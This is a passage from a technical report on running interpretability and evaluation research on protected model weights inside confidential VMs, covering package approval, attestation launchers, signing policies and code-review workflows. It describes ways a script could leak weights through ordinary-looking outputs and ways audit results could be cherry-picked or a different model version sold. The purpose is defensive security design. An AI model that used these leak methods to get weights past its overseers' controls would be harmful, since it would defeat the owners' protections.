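Few environments publish their approval times. Genes & Health, a British genetics study, tells researchers that a software request takes "a few days to a week".

Iveson and Deary (2019), in *Navigating the landscape of non-health administrative data in Scotland*, describe working in a secure room in Edinburgh in 2017 and 2018, where their analysis needed specialist R packages that weren't installed. They filled in seven forms for the packages, then two more for missing dependencies. The installed version of RStudio, their code editor, didn't work with some of the new packages, so they filled in a tenth form for a newer version. At a week per round, the three rounds would have taken three weeks. A lock file submitted at the start would have combined the first two.

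Wider evidence is consistent with this but limited. In *Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024*, his slides on a survey of users, Welpton (2025) reports that once researchers had access, they found import and output procedures the most unclear and bureaucratic part. He doesn't separate software from other imports. Kavianpour and colleagues report that manually importing code after each small change can be "extremely time-consuming", which is the complaint most relevant to exploratory research.

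Some missing packages are widely used. NHS England's *Secure Data Environment roadmap* shows that janitor, a popular R package for cleaning up tables, became available only in April 2025, in a batch with several others.

Some environments, such as Genomics England's, avoid the queue by letting researchers install Python and R packages themselves from the usual repositories. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting new libraries*, the guide for a platform that analyses NHS patient records, suggests copying a package's code, or single functions from it, into one's own project as a short-term fix. This is practical for simple packages, but the copied code counts as research code, and the package review no longer covers it. A long registry queue will lead more researchers to copy code this way.

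Part of the review delay is useful, because a week in the queue would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM and Lightning releases even if the reviewer had noticed nothing. But an automatic seven-day wait gives the same protection without forms, and most packages researchers ask for will already be older than that.

### What carries over to GPU work

The health environments mostly support statistics on tables of patient records. Interpretability work on a large model differs in several ways, including how much the operator trusts the researcher. Approved health researchers are allowed to look at the records, and the Data Safe Haven rates the risk from new packages as low partly because it presumes its researchers are trustworthy. A model owner lets researchers use the weights but not take them away, and has more reason to worry about what they install.

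GPU libraries also depend on one another more tightly than R packages do. A new version of PyTorch or vLLM may need a new driver, which a new R package rarely does, so one request can turn into several that go to people with quite different expertise.

The Edinburgh International Data Facility's *Building and Testing Containers* tells researchers using a GPU cluster inside a secure environment to build a container outside with everything it needs, then import it. The cluster has no network access, so code that tries to fetch a model from the internet will wait for a long time and then fail. Jobs must run from start to finish without user input. The guide recommends one small container per job and advises against general-purpose containers with many tools.

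These rules suit a finished experiment. But a researcher who is still exploring would want one container with many tools and an interactive session, because each missing library means another build outside the environment, possibly another security scan, and another import.

The Edinburgh guide recommends Trivy for the scan, the scanner through which attackers reached LiteLLM. The guide's example command fetches the latest version of Trivy. Teams should pin their security tools as strictly as their libraries.

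### The cost of old versions

A fixed software stack becomes outdated. ABS's undated request form requires Python packages to work with Python 3.9.7, which came out in 2021. Python's developers stopped fixing security flaws in the 3.9 series in October 2025.

PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1 have a flaw that matters a good deal for protected weights (CVE-2025-32434). The function that loads saved files has a safe mode that is supposed to accept only data, but in these versions a specially made file can run code anyway. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw. An owner who approved 2.5.1 and then froze the list of approved packages would be relying on a safety setting that didn't work.

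New models are a more common reason to upgrade. For example, an environment pinned to vLLM 0.18 can't run GLM-5.1 by the recommended route. An evaluator who wants to study a model in the week of its release can't wait a week for an engine update and then another week for a driver update.

Upgrading one package in an otherwise fixed environment can cause conflicts. NHS England's guide warns about this for its shared notebook service, where many packages are already loaded when a researcher installs a different version of one. The remedy is to restart Python, but if the same Python process holds a large model, the researcher then has to load the model again.

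A waiting period also delays repairs. LiteLLM released a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March, and a seven-day rule would have held it back until 6 April. That delay would have been harmless because 1.82.6 was also clean, but the same rule would leave a known PyTorch flaw unpatched for an extra week. A registry needs a faster process for security fixes, in which a reviewer reads only the differences between the old and new versions and approves one exact hash the same day. The reviewer shouldn't skip that reading, because attackers know that people hurry over urgent patches.

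Withdrawing a package is even slower in a confidential VM. A registry can mark the package as revoked within minutes, but a running environment keeps its installed copy. The owner can either refuse to release the key at the next launch or end the session, which erases whatever the researcher had in memory.

### Anthropic and Irregular on the build environment

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes the software that decrypts and runs a model inside a TEE. It treats all third-party content in the image as a risk, including the Python interpreter and precompiled libraries, and recommends starting from an empty base image, removing every unnecessary dependency and auditing the rest.

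The paper applies the same caution to the tools that build the image, such as compilers and shell utilities. It cites a 2016 security talk about build tools for Intel's SGX that developers downloaded over an unencrypted connection. Anyone with enough access to the network could have replaced the tools with malware.

The paper says that all parties should be able to audit the source, and that no single party should control the build without some check on the result. For the most dangerous models, it repeats RAND's requirement that the code in the TEE be specified, audited and signed beforehand.

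This is good advice for an inference server, which the paper describes as a generic loader that might not need frequent changes. The paper explicitly excludes interpretability research from its scope. Even the small scikit-learn example adds five packages, three with compiled code, and PyTorch adds many more. A research team could follow the advice for the program that receives the key and decrypts the weights, but it would have to accept a much larger and less thoroughly audited set of libraries for the experiments.

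### What approved packages can do together

A registry can establish where a package came from and whether it has known flaws. For their build system, Kettle, Arko and Asad similarly trust registries to identify packages but not to rule out malicious intent. A Kettle record therefore proves which packages went into a build, but not whether any of them has a backdoor.

Approving only trustworthy packages leaves the researcher's own code unchecked. Nearly every registry would approve NumPy and Matplotlib, Python's standard plotting library. With a few lines of code, a researcher could use NumPy to turn a block of weights into a grid of grey pixels, and Matplotlib to save it as an image. The image would look like static, while both packages would have worked as intended.

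Operators of secure environments noted in RSE TRE Community's *Safety and security of Python and R package import into TREs* (2023) that anyone who couldn't import a malicious package could write equivalent code inside the environment. They wondered whether strict enough limits on outputs could let researchers import anything, and suggested offering two kinds of environment, a sealed one with free imports and a less sealed one with an approved package list.

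The sealed version depends on checking what comes out, which is itself difficult. Nine of the 22 operators in Kavianpour and colleagues' study said algorithms, software and scripts were very challenging to check, because someone could hide individual records in them. Participants in the 2023 discussion thought checking file size helps, since a few patients' data could slip through in encrypted form but thousands of records probably couldn't. Size helps even more with weights, because copying out 744 GB at the earlier example's limit of one megabyte a day would take about 2,000 years, although the 32-byte key would still fit into the first day's results.

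## Can the base image stay fixed while research code changes?

The base image can stay fixed if it contains a launcher, a small program that accepts research scripts after start-up, hashes each script, records the hash and runs the script. In this approach, called layered attestation, the hardware measures the launcher once, when the confidential VM starts, and a verifier who trusts the launcher can also trust the hashes it reports. A new script then needs a new record but not a new image, and in some designs the weights can stay in memory.

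### One run from start to finish

Suppose a researcher's script reads a model's activations at layer 12. The researcher adds a hook that removes one direction from those activations before they reach layer 13, to see whether the model's answers change. The base image, whose measurement is M, contains the operating system, PyTorch, the inference engine and the launcher.

1. The confidential VM starts. The owner checks an attestation report that contains M and releases the key.

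2. The launcher decrypts the weights and hashes them, which gives the model hash m.

3. The researcher sends the new script over an encrypted connection. The launcher hashes it before running it, which gives the script hash h.

4. The launcher runs the script in a sandbox and collects the result r, such as a table of accuracies.

5. The launcher calculates H(h || m || r), puts this value in the report data, and requests a new attestation report from the processor.

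6. The researcher publishes the report together with the script, m and r, so that readers can repeat the calculation.

The report data holds only 64 bytes, so the launcher hashes the three values together instead of listing them. Imamura packs several hashes into one field the same way. Because h and m have fixed lengths, a reader can always tell where r begins.

Hashing alone may not keep a short result private. An accuracy percentage with one decimal place has only 1,001 possible values, so anyone who knows h and m can try them all until the hash matches. Adding a long random number to the hashed values prevents this. If the verifier needs to know that the run was recent, the launcher should also add the verifier's nonce.

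A reader who has inspected the launcher's source and reproduced M can conclude that a genuine chip ran this launcher, and that the launcher ran this exact script on weights with hash m and got r. M also identifies the versions of PyTorch and the engine. But the script's hash doesn't show that the script matches its description. The test prompts, settings and random seed may also differ from those the reader expects, unless the launcher hashed them too.

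The reader also can't tell how many other runs there were. Imamura warns that a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so whoever relies on the results should specify the required tests beforehand.

The final report is of little use to the model owner because it exists only after the script has used the weights. An owner who wants to decide beforehand whether to allow the script needs a launcher that sends h and waits for a signed answer before giving the script access to the model.

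### Keeping the launcher out of the script's reach

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, describes an attestation report as a signed link between the launch measurement and data that the guest chooses. The hardware doesn't check whether that data is true, so a correct launch measurement is evidence for the script hash only if the launcher alone can choose the report data.

A badly designed launcher might load the script into its own Python process. The script could then overwrite the variable that holds h, and the processor would sign the false value alongside a correct M. A script with administrator rights could also bypass the launcher and request a report directly, with arbitrary report data. M would still be correct, because it describes the software at launch.

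In *duet*, Akkus and Rimac describe the same weakness in tools that run ordinary programs inside Intel's older SGX. These tools put the service and any outside code in one address space (the memory a process can read and write), so the outside code can secretly change the service's state. At a minimum, the launcher needs its own process and user account, and the script's account must have no access to the attestation device or the launcher's keys.

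*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter sandbox. The parties first agree on a manifest that lists who may contribute code and data, how the programs connect, and who receives which output. A measured agent locks the manifest for the life of the VM. The agent compares the permissions each incoming program requests with the manifest and discards the program if they don't match. Accepted programs run in WebAssembly, which limits them to the resources their host has granted.

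Thijsman and colleagues describe a manifest that lists each program's owner and permissions but not its hash, so an edited hook would fit the same manifest if it requested the same permissions. In their tests, which used only a CPU, the slowdown ranged from negligible for programs that read memory in order to about a factor of two for programs that read it out of order. PyTorch on a GPU needs direct access to the driver, so WebAssembly suits it poorly. A GPU laboratory would probably have to use containers or a separate VM. Thijsman and colleagues consider containers a weaker barrier.

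They also acknowledge that their sandbox controls which channels exist but not what passes through them. For example, a script with permission to write a results file can write model weights into it.

Changing the manifest requires a full reset. Thijsman and colleagues contrast this with Microsoft's Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, where participants can change the rules by vote, and consider that flexibility a weakness. It may help exploratory research, though, because the owner and the researcher could agree to allow a new kind of script without reloading 744 GB of weights.

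Even if the launcher is isolated, one script's hooks can affect the next script. With vllm-lens, hooks run inside the inference engine's process, where they can change the engine or the weights on the GPU. If a script sets part of a weight matrix to zero and doesn't restore it, the next script runs on a damaged model, but its report still contains the original m. To avoid this, the launcher can restart the engine from a clean copy of the weights after each script, which would take about 70 seconds for the 744 GB model at the well-tuned speeds estimated earlier. Otherwise, the launcher has to record every script that ran before the current one.

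### Binding each script to its result

Schnabl and colleagues built a working version of the report-data method for AI safety benchmarks. Their protocol, Attestable Audits, runs as follows.

1. A TEE starts from a public image, generates a key pair, and publishes an attestation that contains the image's measurements and the public key.

2. The model developer checks the attestation and sends the encrypted weights. The auditor does the same with the audit code and test data, so neither party sees the other's files.

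3. The TEE runs the audit code in a sandbox and collects one aggregated result.

4. The TEE publishes the result, together with an attestation that contains the hashes of the model and the audit, in a public log.

5. The TEE shuts down.

Under the protocol, the developer serves the model to users after the audit from another TEE, which hashes the weights and stops if they differ from the audited ones. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the audit result. This addresses the common worry that a company may submit one model for evaluation and sell another.

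The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to four bits per parameter, on the CPU of an Amazon server. The team sent the model 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. They compared the TEE with an ordinary CPU machine using the same number of cores, and with a GPU running the model at higher precision.

| | TEE | CPU without TEE | GPU without TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
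| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By these prices, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The headline figure of 21.7 times matches the ratio for the CPU machine without a TEE. Both ratios mostly reflect the lack of a GPU, so they are a poor guide to current costs. Schnabl and colleagues expected a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to about five times, but Asad and Grunseid measured a far smaller loss of 1 to 3% on B200s.

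Accuracy is lower in the TEE partly because the model is compressed. A separate attestation records that a TEE made the compressed model from the original, but it can't show that the two behave alike. A reader should therefore check whether m refers to the original or the compressed model.

The protocol's pseudocode also does not match its description in the text. According to the text, the final attestation binds the result to the model and the audit. In the pseudocode, the attestation contains only the hashes of the model and the audit, and the TEE publishes the result separately. An attestation produced this way would fit any result. Implementers should fix this by including the result, r, in the report data.

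If the auditor adds a hook, the image stays the same, but the developer has to send the weights again because the TEE shuts down after each audit. For the 744 GB model on the well-tuned system, this would take about four minutes, compared with five for a full restart with a new image. Schnabl and colleagues want a fresh environment for each session so that nothing carries over from the last one. That is a good reason when different parties run the audits, but less persuasive when one researcher makes 50 edits a day.

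In *ManaTEE*, Sun and Choi describe a similar framework that started at TikTok and is now open source. The two parties agree on an evaluation script, either a standard benchmark or their own, and the TEE runs it on the hidden model. The TEE then signs the result together with a nonce and the hashes of the model and script. Adding a hook changes the script's hash, and the parties must agree on the new script before it runs.

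Sun and Choi write that even a malicious script can't take the model out of the TEE. A TEE alone doesn't guarantee this, because the script runs inside the TEE and could hide the model in the results it sends out.

### Results that carry their code version

Recording hashes is useful to science even when the parties trust each other. Suppose two colleagues report accuracies of 61% and 66%, and someone recently fixed a scorer that rejected "42." as an answer. If each result has its script hash attached, they can tell at once whether both used the corrected scorer. Schnabl and colleagues point out that their system also prevents ordinary mistakes, such as mixing up audit results or deploying the wrong version of a model.

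The hash is useful only if someone keeps the script, because the script can't be recovered from its hash. An evaluator with secret test prompts can publish their hash now and reveal the prompts later, so that readers can confirm they were the ones used.

The same code and model can still give different results. In Attestable Audits, the TEE and two CPU set-ups ran the same compressed model on the same benchmarks with a fixed random seed, but their MMLU scores ranged from 48.6% to 52.6%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences to random sampling of the answers. Repeating a result exactly therefore requires the settings and seed as well as the code, and may still not be possible.

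### Recording code as it arrives

A launcher can also add each script's hash to a runtime register, in TDX or a virtual TPM, before running the script. The weights stay loaded, and nobody has to approve the script unless the owner requires it.

Unlike a separate report for each run, the register keeps earlier scripts in the record. If a researcher tries 40 hooks and publishes only the last, a report with H(h || m || r) shows one script. With the register, the researcher has to supply the hashes of all 40 or the calculation won't match. This makes it harder to present a lucky result as the first attempt, and would also reveal the earlier script that damaged the model. But the register resets to zero when the VM restarts, so a researcher could run the failures in one session and the success in another. The owner would have to keep a list of sessions to prevent this.

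The method depends on an unbroken chain of checks below the launcher. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, explains that software can add memory to a TEE after launch without changing the launch measurement. Each program therefore has to check the next one before starting it.

ANSSI judged in October 2025 that nobody could check the whole chain on the confidential VMs cloud companies then sold. Customers often couldn't review the initial firmware or the virtual TPM, and the checks usually stopped once the kernel started. A team can already build the full chain on a rented physical machine that it controls, but ANSSI warns that this takes expertise.

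The duet system by Akkus and Rimac puts the recorder outside the VM. A small controller runs in its own SGX enclave, where anyone can check its code by attestation. It starts the confidential VM and holds the only key for remote login. To install or run something, an administrator sends the command to the controller, which logs it, runs it on the VM, and logs the output. Other parties can read the log before they trust the VM with their data.

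The VM has an "in-update" mode, in which the controller accepts commands, and an "in-service" mode, in which it refuses them. Before the VM returns to "in-update" mode, the controller kills all long-running processes that the administrator started, so that no later command can copy secrets out of their memory. In a research setting, the researcher would give the commands, and the owner would read the log before releasing the weights.

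Installing a new hook would therefore stop the inference engine and remove the model from the GPUs. The owner would then read the new log entries and release the key again. But killing processes doesn't erase files, so the engine must never write decrypted weights to disk.

The controller is only about 1,000 lines of Python, so an owner could realistically read all of it. But Akkus and Rimac assume that the cloud provider doesn't tamper with the root file system, because the attestation report covers only the firmware. On Microsoft's cloud, where they tested the system, users also have to trust closed firmware and Microsoft's attestation service. A research version should pin the base image, because the prototype starts from whichever Ubuntu image is newest, which can change between runs.

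### Accepting containers by policy

Confidential Containers starts a confidential VM with a policy that lists the permitted containers. According to Imamura, the verifier checks the launch measurement, the policy's hash and the container hash inside the policy.

If the new hook is part of the container, the container's hash changes, and so does the policy that lists that hash. The policy's own hash enters the attestation report when the VM starts, so the researcher has to start a new VM and reload the weights. Contrast, an Edgeless Systems product that uses this method, has a central coordinator that keeps a list of permitted policies, and someone has to add the new policy to that list.

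Edgeless Systems warns that Contrast doesn't check the integrity of volumes other than the container's root volume. If researchers avoided all this by keeping the hook in a separate folder and attaching that folder to an unchanged container, the policy would still match, and nobody would have a record of the hook.

Typing code into a running container is not a safe alternative either. Red Hat tells customers they must at least disable the request that runs a new command inside a container, because a cluster administrator could use it to read sensitive data. Edgeless Systems' *Advanced debugging* describes how to turn on a debugging shell, but calls this inherently insecure and rules it out when sensitive data is involved.

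A policy can also permit a few named commands. Confidential DevHub's *Custom initdata* gives an example that allows one command to fetch a file and another to show the kernel version. A research environment could permit a single command that passes a script to the launcher. The container and its policy would then stay the same from one hook to the next, and the launcher would record each script. This looks like the most practical way to use Confidential Containers for exploratory work, although the research team or the owner would have to provide the launcher.

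Another option is to keep the VM running and check each container as it arrives. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes such a design for Kubernetes, the standard software for running containers on many machines. In one configuration, a program inside each confidential VM rejects any container whose hash is missing from a signed list. When a researcher writes a new hook, someone adds the new container's hash to the list and signs the list again. If a separate container holds the weights, they could probably stay in memory while the researcher's container restarts.

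### Accepting software by its signer

A signer-based policy names a public key instead of a hash. Google's Confidential Space tutorial gives an example with two fictional banks. Secundus Bank writes a program that counts Primus Bank's customers in a given city. Primus reads the code, signs the container and stores the signature. Google's verifier checks the signature, and any container Primus has signed can access the customer data. When Secundus publishes a new version, Primus reviews and signs it but doesn't have to change the policy.

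Several other systems support similar rules.

- Intel's SGX reports the hash of the key that signed a program (MRSIGNER) as well as the hash of the program itself (MRENCLAVE), and a verifier can accept either.

- Amazon's Nitro Enclaves have a register, PCR8, for the signing certificate. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* explains that rules based on PCR8 keep working when the image changes, whereas PCR0 changes with the image. Another register, PCR1, covers only the kernel and start-up files. An owner could require an exact PCR1 along with the right signer, which would fix the operating system and let the application change.

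- In Confidential Containers, the policy can name a container, the type of signature and the key to check it with, as Confidential Containers' *Signed Images* shows. Red Hat delivers that key to the VM after attestation.

Google says that signatures don't weaken security compared with exact hashes, because the trust boundaries stay the same. That holds in its tutorial, where Primus owns the data and also signs the code, but not if the data owner gives the signing key to somebody else. Google also acknowledges in the tutorial that signatures delegate some trust to the signer.

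How much waiting the policy removes depends on who signs the hooks. If the owner's staff sign every hook, the researcher still waits for them, and the owner saves only the work of updating a list. If the researcher holds the key, there is no wait, but the owner no longer checks anything before the code runs. An independent auditor could hold the key as a compromise, but would have to respond within minutes to keep up with exploratory work.

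Whoever steals the signing key can get any code accepted, including a hook that copies weights, and every later attestation report will still pass the policy. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its guidance on protected models, lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator among the threats that confidential computing doesn't cover. The holder of the signing key has power similar to that of these administrators. The owner should keep the key in protected hardware and publish every signature in a log, so that an unexpected one stands out.

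If a reviewer signs a hook and later finds a flaw in it, the signature remains valid. SGX programs carry a security version number for this reason, and a verifier can reject any program whose number is below a chosen minimum. A signer-based policy for research code needs a similar minimum version or a list of withdrawn hashes.

### The same hook under each scheme

The table shows what happens when the researcher adds the hook at layer 12. For schemes that check whole images, we assume the hook is part of the container or program image.

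| Scheme | What changes | Do the weights reload? | Who must act before the hook runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | Audit hash in the report | Yes | The auditor sends the code, and the developer resends the weights |
| ManaTEE | Script hash in the signed result | Not specified | Both parties agree on the script |
| Launcher with a runtime register | Register and log | Only onto the GPUs, if the engine has to restart | Nobody, unless the owner requires approval |
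| duet | The controller's log | Yes | The owner reads the log and releases the key again |
| Confidential Containers, exact hashes | Container hash and policy hash | Yes, in a new VM | Someone approves the new policy |
| C8s, signed list | Container hash and list | Possibly not | Whoever signs the list |
| Confidential Space, signed container | Container hash, but not the policy | Yes, in a new VM | Whoever holds the signing key |
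| Nitro, signing certificate | PCR0 and PCR2, but not PCR8 | Yes | Whoever holds the signing key |
| SGX, signer identity | MRENCLAVE, but not MRSIGNER | Yes | Whoever holds the signing key |

A launcher with a runtime register suits rapid edits best, because it is the only scheme here that clearly avoids both starting a new VM and waiting for a person's decision. But it gives the owner the least control before the code runs. An owner can combine schemes, for example by requiring an exact hash for the base image and a valid signature for each script. The slow-changing software then gets a thorough review, and someone who steals the script-signing key can't use it to replace the launcher.

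### What a fixed base measurement is worth

If the launcher runs any Python file it receives, the owner can learn from M that the machine keeps accurate records, but very little about what the machine will do. M is more useful if the launcher also enforces limits, such as a maximum size for results or a ban on network connections, because the owner can read those rules in the launcher's source and know that they apply to every script. General-purpose parts of the base, such as Python, are then less of a concern, as long as scripts can't escape their sandbox.

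Ready-made base images also don't support enough GPUs for the largest models. Confidential Space supports only one confidential GPU, according to Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*, and Red Hat has the same limit for each group of containers that shares a VM. A 744 GB model needs several GPUs. Pour Demain's study on eight H200s showed that the hardware can support this, but for now a team has to put together its own base image.

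No base image stays fixed for long. Google supports each version of the Confidential Space image for about six months, and a policy can require a version that is still supported. Requiring the latest version is much stricter, since each version is the latest for only about a month. Google Cloud advises against this requirement for long sessions, because a running VM can fail its next check when a newer image comes out.

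A research team will often need a new base sooner than that. The launcher can accept a new Python library the same way it accepts a script, as a bundle of files with its own hash. It can't safely accept a GPU driver this way, because the driver runs in the kernel and could interfere with the launcher. A new driver therefore needs a new base image, a new M and a full restart.

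## Who approves each code change, and what can they check?

A launcher can record exactly which script is about to use the weights, but someone still has to decide whether to allow that script. In a 2024 trial, two organisations spent more than 20 times as long writing and agreeing on the code as the machine spent running it. They could save time by reading less of the code or by leaving part of the review to software, but either makes it easier to miss a script that hides weights in ordinary-looking results.

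### What a reviewer looks for

A matching hash shows only that the script is the one somebody approved. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes a small program that passes requests on to language models. Its users audit the source, rebuild the program and accept only the resulting measurement. According to the paper, the audit "rests on review rather than proof", so it makes malicious code harder to hide but can't rule it out.

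OpenMined is a nonprofit whose PySyft software lets one organisation run code on another's private data. Its *Review FL Jobs* covers federated learning, in which researchers send their code to the data instead of collecting the data in one place. It advises the approver to check who sent the job and which dataset it requests, then read the main script to make sure that it only trains a model and doesn't print or export raw records. The dependency file should list only trusted libraries. The approval covers only that version of the code. *Syft Code Policies* explains that each submitted function also comes with an input policy and an output policy, so an approver can compare the code with what its author declared.

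These checks catch careless mistakes but would probably miss the script described earlier, which uses NumPy and Matplotlib to turn weights into a grey image, because it prints nothing and imports only trusted libraries. To catch it, the approver would have to trace every value in the output back to its source and question whether the plot needs a million pixels.

A review also exposes the code to the other side. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define this kind of conflict with sets. P_M is what the model owner M wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner needs to learn from the evaluator E. P_E and R_E are the same two sets for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when

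P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide. Code review fits this definition well. The owner needs to read the research code to protect the weights, but the researcher may want to hide the test method, since a developer who knows the metric can train a model to meet it. The researcher needs to read the inference code to protect the test prompts, but that code can reveal the model's architecture, sampling method and safeguards.

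### Half an hour to approve a test of GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the 2024 trial, which OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Nothing in the trial was secret. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, stood in for a confidential test.

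The researcher wrote the evaluation code against mock versions of the model and data, then submitted it with policies for its inputs, outputs and execution. Staff at both organisations, who could check the attestation themselves, reviewed the code and policies and then signed everything that would run. The protected machine received the real model and data, ran the evaluation, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

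With everyone on one call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The transfer, the computation and the delivery of the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and preparing and approving the computation took the other 26 minutes and 52 seconds. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues consider the second figure more important, because ordinary engineering can shorten the transfer, but nobody yet knows how to make two organisations agree faster. Participants also said the process showed them too much technical detail, and they wanted something closer to the lock icon in a web browser.

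At that rate, 20 approvals would take 9 hours 21 minutes (20 × 28 minutes 3 seconds), or just under nine hours without the machine time. Either figure is more than five times the 1.6 hours that 20 full restarts take on the well-tuned system, and the approvals would also occupy staff at both organisations.

The calculation is only an illustration, because it multiplies a single measurement of an unusual event. The 28 minutes covered a new evaluation that the parties prepared together, and a reviewer who already knows a script could approve a one-line edit much faster. But nobody had anything to lose in the trial, so reviewers protecting real weights would read more carefully. They also wouldn't spend all day on a call waiting for the next edit.

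Beers and Toner (2025) write in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that running the evaluation in the same trial took under two hours once the model and dataset were on the protected machine. This excludes the transfer and seems to exclude the approval, whereas the 28 minutes include both. The two accounts don't strictly conflict, but "under two hours" would be an unusual way to describe 71 seconds, so Beers and Toner may have had a longer run in mind. The 28-minute figure is the one to use for approval times.

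### The Gemini evaluation

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial didn't protect anyone's real secrets. The trial that protected real secrets took place in the summer of 2026. AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts that no model had ever processed, chosen from a reserve set of the AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts.

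| | 2024 trial | 2026 trial with AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proprietary |
| Test data | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, public | Unused AILuminate prompts, secret |
| Processor | AMD SEV-SNP on Microsoft's cloud | Intel TDX on Google's cloud |
| GPU | NVIDIA H100 | One NVIDIA H100 with 80 GB |
| Code the other side could read | All of it | Part of it |
| Published time | 28 min 3 s | None |

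Trask and colleagues set out the workflow in seven steps.

1. The model owner gathers the weights and inference code, and the evaluator gathers the prompts and evaluation code. They confirm that they want to work together.

2. One of them starts the protected machine and pays for it. This party can switch the machine off but has no other special powers.

3. Each party asks the machine for a signed measurement of its software.

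4. If their code has to fit together closely, each party can upload a mock version of its model or benchmark for the other to test against.

5. Each party uploads its private files and its code, with parts of the code redacted if necessary.

6. Each party reads the other's redacted code and approves or rejects it.

7. Once both have approved, the machine runs the code and sends the result to whichever party they chose when they submitted it.

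The private files arrive in step 5, before anyone has approved the code that will use them. PySyft has to keep them apart until step 7, which is why both parties check its measurement in step 3. This order helps with exploratory work because a second script would need a new approval but not a new transfer of the weights, if the machine stayed on. In the published framework, however, the machine shuts down after the evaluation.

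According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI decrypted and graded the model's answers. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for the model.

### Approving code with parts blacked out

Redaction addresses the mutual privacy problem. Trask and colleagues reason that even secret code consists of small standard operations, such as adding two arrays, that aren't secret. If none of the operations in the hidden part can send data out of the machine, the other party doesn't need to read that part. A program called syft-restrict checks that the hidden lines call only operations from an agreed list, and the other party receives an attested statement of the result.

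Take the hook from the previous section, which removes one direction from a model's activations. If a is the activation vector and d is a direction of length 1, the hook calculates

a′ = a − (a · d)d

With a = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), the dot product a · d is 3, and subtracting 3d from a gives (0, 4). The hook needs only a dot product, a multiplication and a subtraction. A researcher could hide these lines from the owner, along with the method for choosing d, and the check would still pass. If the next edit used the same operations in a different order, a tool could approve it within seconds.

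But operations that seem harmless can also leak weights. Multiplying a weight matrix by the vector (1, 0, 0, …) gives its first column, and any useful list would include matrix multiplication. If the hidden lines can read the matrix and write to the results, they can copy the matrix out one column at a time without making a network call. The owner therefore also has to control which variables the hidden lines can read and how much data the results can contain.

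Evaluators can tell from the list that hidden inference code cannot send their prompts out, but not that customers get the same model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that owners have a commercial incentive to use one version for evaluations and sell another. For example, an extra safety filter in the evaluation version would pass the check if it were made of approved operations.

In the Gemini trial, AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all of Google's inference code. Trask and colleagues admit that they couldn't check all of it against the list either, because some parts used Google's own implementations instead of open-source operations. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say without qualification in Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. That may well be true, but AVERI had to take part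 of it on trust.

The same problem would affect researchers who write their own GPU kernels. A new Triton kernel isn't a standard operation, so it isn't on any existing list, and someone has to read it.

Trask and colleagues conclude that the human coordination required for legal agreements and code review has replaced hardware speed as the main obstacle. They don't report how long the approvals took, so the 2024 trial is still the only one with a published approval time. Their conclusion is plausible for an evaluation that fits on one GPU and runs once. In exploratory work on a very large model, both the coordination and hardware delays recur, and a poorly tuned system can take 24 minutes to restart after each edit.

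### Reading only what changed

A reviewer who approved yesterday's script could read just the lines that have changed since then. If each edit took two minutes to read, which is a guess, 20 edits would take 40 minutes to read instead of nine hours of meetings.

Each edit can look harmless even when the script as a whole isn't. Suppose the first edit stores layer 12's weight matrix in a variable called "extra" to calculate its average. The reviewer approves this because an average reveals almost nothing. The next day, another edit adds "extra" to the list of variables that the script saves. This change is one word long and doesn't mention weights, so the reviewer has to remember the first edit or look it up to see the problem. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) makes the general point that code review depends on context beyond the changed lines.

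Reviewers can reduce this risk by keeping the full script open and tracing every variable that an edit touches. The signed approval should contain the hashes of the old and new versions, so that nobody can apply an approved edit to a different script. Rereading the whole script weekly would also help the owner find mistakes, but only after a bad script had already used the weights.

Researchers gain less than the full 40 minutes, because the reviewer has to be available whenever an edit arrives. A two-minute approval can take an hour if the reviewer is in a meeting. A stream of small edits also shows the owner every hypothesis the researcher tried and dropped, which a finished script would not. The owner could then start fixing or hiding a problem before the researcher had confirmed it.

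This method suits scripts better than libraries. A vLLM upgrade can contain weeks of other people's edits, and reading them could take longer than the study itself.

### Templates that the owner approves in advance

If a study mostly repeats one procedure with different settings, the owner can approve the procedure once. *Auto Approval*, a guide to a background program for OpenMined's software, gives an example in which the owner records the hash of the script, main.py, but allows the settings file, params.json, to change. The program checks for new jobs every five seconds and approves a job if the script's hash matches, the job contains exactly those two files, and the sender is on a list of permitted users.

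The program would then approve moving a probe from layer 12 to layer 20 in a few seconds, at any time of day. Adding a hook would change the script's hash, so a person would have to review the job.

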